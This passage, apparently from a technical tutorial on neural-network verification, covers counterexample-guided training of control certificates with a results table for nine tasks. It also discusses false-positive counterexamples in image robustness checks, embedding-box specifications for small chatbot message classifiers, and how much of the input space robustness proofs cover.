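| Reduce both weights | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both repairs correct the reported counterexample and change the weights by 0.6 in total, but only the second makes the network robust. To rule out the first, the developer can require a positive margin at all five vertices of the network's linear pieces. Changing the last layer does not move those pieces, so positive margins at the vertices guarantee a positive margin everywhere in the square. For the same reason, methods that compute the whole set of failing inputs are useful for repair.

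### A counterexample-guided training loop

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) alternates between training a network and verifying it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, CEGIS adds it to the training data and trains the network again. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that this works on many different problems, even though the training step is imprecise.

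Researchers often use the loop to train certificates, which are functions that prove a control system stable or safe. A Lyapunov function V, for example, gives each state a number, much like an energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that V must be zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. If these conditions hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, the system approaches the target from every starting point in that region. A state where V does not decrease is a counterexample.

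In one example from *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a candidate Lyapunov function with eight ReLUs divided a two-dimensional region into 16 linear pieces. The verifier found violations in ten pieces and returned a counterexample for each, which the program could use for further training.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained safety certificates for nine control tasks. Each certificate marks a state x as safe if V(x) ≤ 0. It is valid if every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint and is followed by a state also marked safe. With a valid certificate, a system that starts in a state marked safe never violates the constraint.

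A car heading for a wall too fast to stop still satisfies the constraint until it hits the wall. If V marks its current state as safe, at least one state on the way to the crash must break one of the two conditions, and that state is a counterexample.

The loop works as follows:

1. Train V on randomly chosen states.
2. Use a gradient search to find many counterexamples at once, train V on them, and repeat.
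3. When the search stops finding counterexamples, use a mixed-integer solver to check the entire state space.
4. If the solver proves both conditions, stop. Otherwise, add its counterexample to the training data and return to step 2.

The gradient search comes first because a newly trained certificate usually has many counterexamples, and each run of the solver returns only one. In the results table, the training time excludes step 1 but includes failed checks by the solver. The last column gives the estimated share of truly safe states that the final certificate marks as safe, based on simulations from random starting states.

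| Task | State variables | Training time | Solver checks | Time for final proof | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 28.5 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31.4 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175.0 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 184.7 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75.0% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55.3 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 90.6% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83.3 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40.4% |
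| Point mass | 4 | 321.7 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59.4% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 853.8 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40.3% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 333.7 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87.2% |

The loop produced a verified certificate for every task. For the robot arm, the solver found counterexamples in 14 of its 15 checks after the gradient search had stopped finding any.

The robot dog example shows why verification matters. Other researchers had used an unverified certificate as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this certificate marked as safe, but from which the robot went on to violate its safety constraint. Their own certificate marked every state on the robot's path as unsafe.

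Seven of the nine tasks had nonlinear dynamics or constraints, which the mixed-integer solver could not handle directly. Yang and colleagues replaced these with small neural networks trained to imitate them. The proofs and counterexamples therefore apply to these networks, and a developer would still need to test each counterexample on the original system.

### Why training on counterexamples is not a guarantee

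The guarantee comes from the solver's final check, not from the training. Correcting the network at one point can leave nearby points wrong, as in the repair example, and can undo earlier corrections elsewhere.

The loop may also never reach a successful check. Yang and colleagues list four ways it can fail:

- The gradient search keeps finding counterexamples that training cannot eliminate.
- The solver keeps finding counterexamples that the gradient search misses.
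- The solver runs out of time.
- The certificate ends up marking no state as safe.

A certificate that marks no state as safe passes verification, because both conditions apply only to states marked safe. Training on counterexamples pushes the certificate towards marking fewer states as safe, because removing that mark from a state can remove a counterexample. To counteract this, Yang and colleagues also trained the certificate to include states that satisfy the constraint and enter the safe region in one step. Even so, two of the final certificates recognised only about 40% of the safe states.

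An incomplete verifier may return some points that are not counterexamples. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) gives an example in which a function g must be zero or less throughout a region. The verifier evaluates g on a grid and accepts the certificate only if every value is low enough to rule out a positive value between grid points. If this requires values of −0.05 or less and g is −0.02 at some grid point, the verifier rejects the certificate and returns that point, even though the condition holds there and may hold everywhere in the region.

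Preciado calls these "diagnostic points" and counts a point as a true counterexample only if a bound proves that g is positive there. Training on diagnostic points can still increase the safety margin. Every certificate the system accepts is valid, but Preciado's guarantee that the loop will finish depends on idealised assumptions about training.

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues add that CEGIS often needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend certified training instead. They divide the state space into boxes, train the network to raise the lower bound in each, and split any box whose bound remains too low. They also suggest continuing to train on counterexamples. On a two-dimensional quadrotor task, certified training produced a network five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

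### When a person would also find the image ambiguous

A small change can turn an untidy 0 into an image that could reasonably be read as a 0 or a 6. If the network changes its answer to 6, the image is a valid counterexample to the formal specification, but a person might not call the answer wrong.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often counterexamples are false positives. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for the altered image, and a true positive otherwise. The expert may accept more than one label for the same image.

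They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. The verifier found thousands of counterexamples, so they used a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine MNIST classifiers, or four of 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers, chose it. By this standard, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

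The researchers then checked the results by hand for one network from each dataset, at ε = 0.03:

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Of these, true positives according to the researchers | 13 | 4 |
| Additional false positives found by the researchers | 44 | 27 |
| Total false positives according to the researchers | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

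The paper gives the MNIST rate as 12.86%, but its counts give 11.4%. In both cases, most counterexamples showed real errors. However, the classifiers were a poor substitute for human judgement, identifying only 35 of the 79 false positives on MNIST.

For each of the three MNIST networks, the classifiers found a lower share of false positives at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03, even though a larger ε allows greater changes to an image. This may be because images with counterexamples at a small radius are more often ambiguous to begin with.

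Afzal and colleagues also changed the specification to allow any label that the group of classifiers had accepted for the original image, then reran the verifier on the same MNIST network. Proofs rose from 294 to 307, and the verifier found 682 counterexamples, of which only 22 (3.2%) were false positives. True positives rose from 616 to 660, which suggests that many images with an ambiguous counterexample also had a clear one.

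These rates may not apply to other datasets or larger changes, and the judges were the researchers themselves.

### Points that do not correspond to any sentence

Language poses a different problem, because the verifier may search a continuous region that contains only a few real inputs. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition tests small classifiers meant to screen messages to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is a robot. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designers built the regions:

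1. Take a sentence from the class that the filter should recognise.
2. Create variations with the same meaning by changing characters or words, or by rephrasing the sentence with a language model.
3. Convert each variation into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents the sentence.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers every variation the designers generated, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. For example, if two sentences had the two-number embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also include (0, 1), and perhaps no sentence has that embedding. A developer who gets such a counterexample knows that the classifier fails somewhere in the box, but not whether a user could trigger the error.

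The box may also wrongly exclude a rephrasing that the designers did not generate, or include a sentence with a different meaning.

Word substitutions avoid the problem of points that match no sentence. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. A program can run a small classifier on all of them, and every failure is a sentence the developer can read. A 20-word sentence has about 95 trillion versions, which would take three years to check at a million per second. Bounds can help at that size, but the developer should still look for an actual sentence that fails. Someone also has to check that the substitutions preserve the meaning.

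### Regions based on realistic changes

Image regions can have the same problem. The MetaRoom benchmark is about small camera movements, but its specifications give each pixel a separate range that covers all the values it takes during the movement. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a simplification of the original problem, whose only input is the camera's movement. Because the pixels can vary independently, the region includes images that no camera position would produce.

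A better approach is to let the verifier search over possible changes to the image. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds layers in front of the classifier that turn a description of the change, such as an angle of rotation, into an altered image. A counterexample is then a specific angle that the developer can try.

A generative model can produce images with changes that are hard to describe with a formula. One competition benchmark combines an MNIST classifier with a model trained to produce slanted versions of digits. The verifier searches a ball of possible inputs to the generative model, centred on a typical change for the given image. Every counterexample corresponds to an image that the developer can inspect.

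But the result depends on how well the generative model represents real changes. It may produce unrealistic images, which lead to irrelevant counterexamples. It may also fail to produce some realistic images, so the classifier could pass verification and still fail on an actual slanted digit.

### Inputs outside the region

Most robustness proofs apply only within small balls around test inputs. For MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, a ball with ε = 0.1 fills at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of the space of possible images. Nearly all of that space is noise, but the balls also leave out most real digits, because a newly written digit will usually differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel.

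Certified accuracy on test images can still be a useful statistical estimate. If a verifier proves robustness for 90% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, it would probably do so for 89.4% to 90.6% of new images from the same source. The estimate may be wrong if the source changes, and the developer has to run the verifier on a new image to get a guarantee for it.

If a network has only a few inputs, a specification can cover much more of the input space. The properties of the aircraft networks cover large regions, though Ladner and colleagues note that these are only part of the state space. The properties also concern individual advisories, so proving them does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, which depends on how both move as well.

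Control certificates can cover every state within set limits. The competition's cersyve benchmark, based on the nine tasks above, requires both safety conditions to hold for all of these states. This is practical partly because each task has only two to six state variables. The guarantee applies only to states that the certificate marks as safe, and only if the model of the system is accurate.
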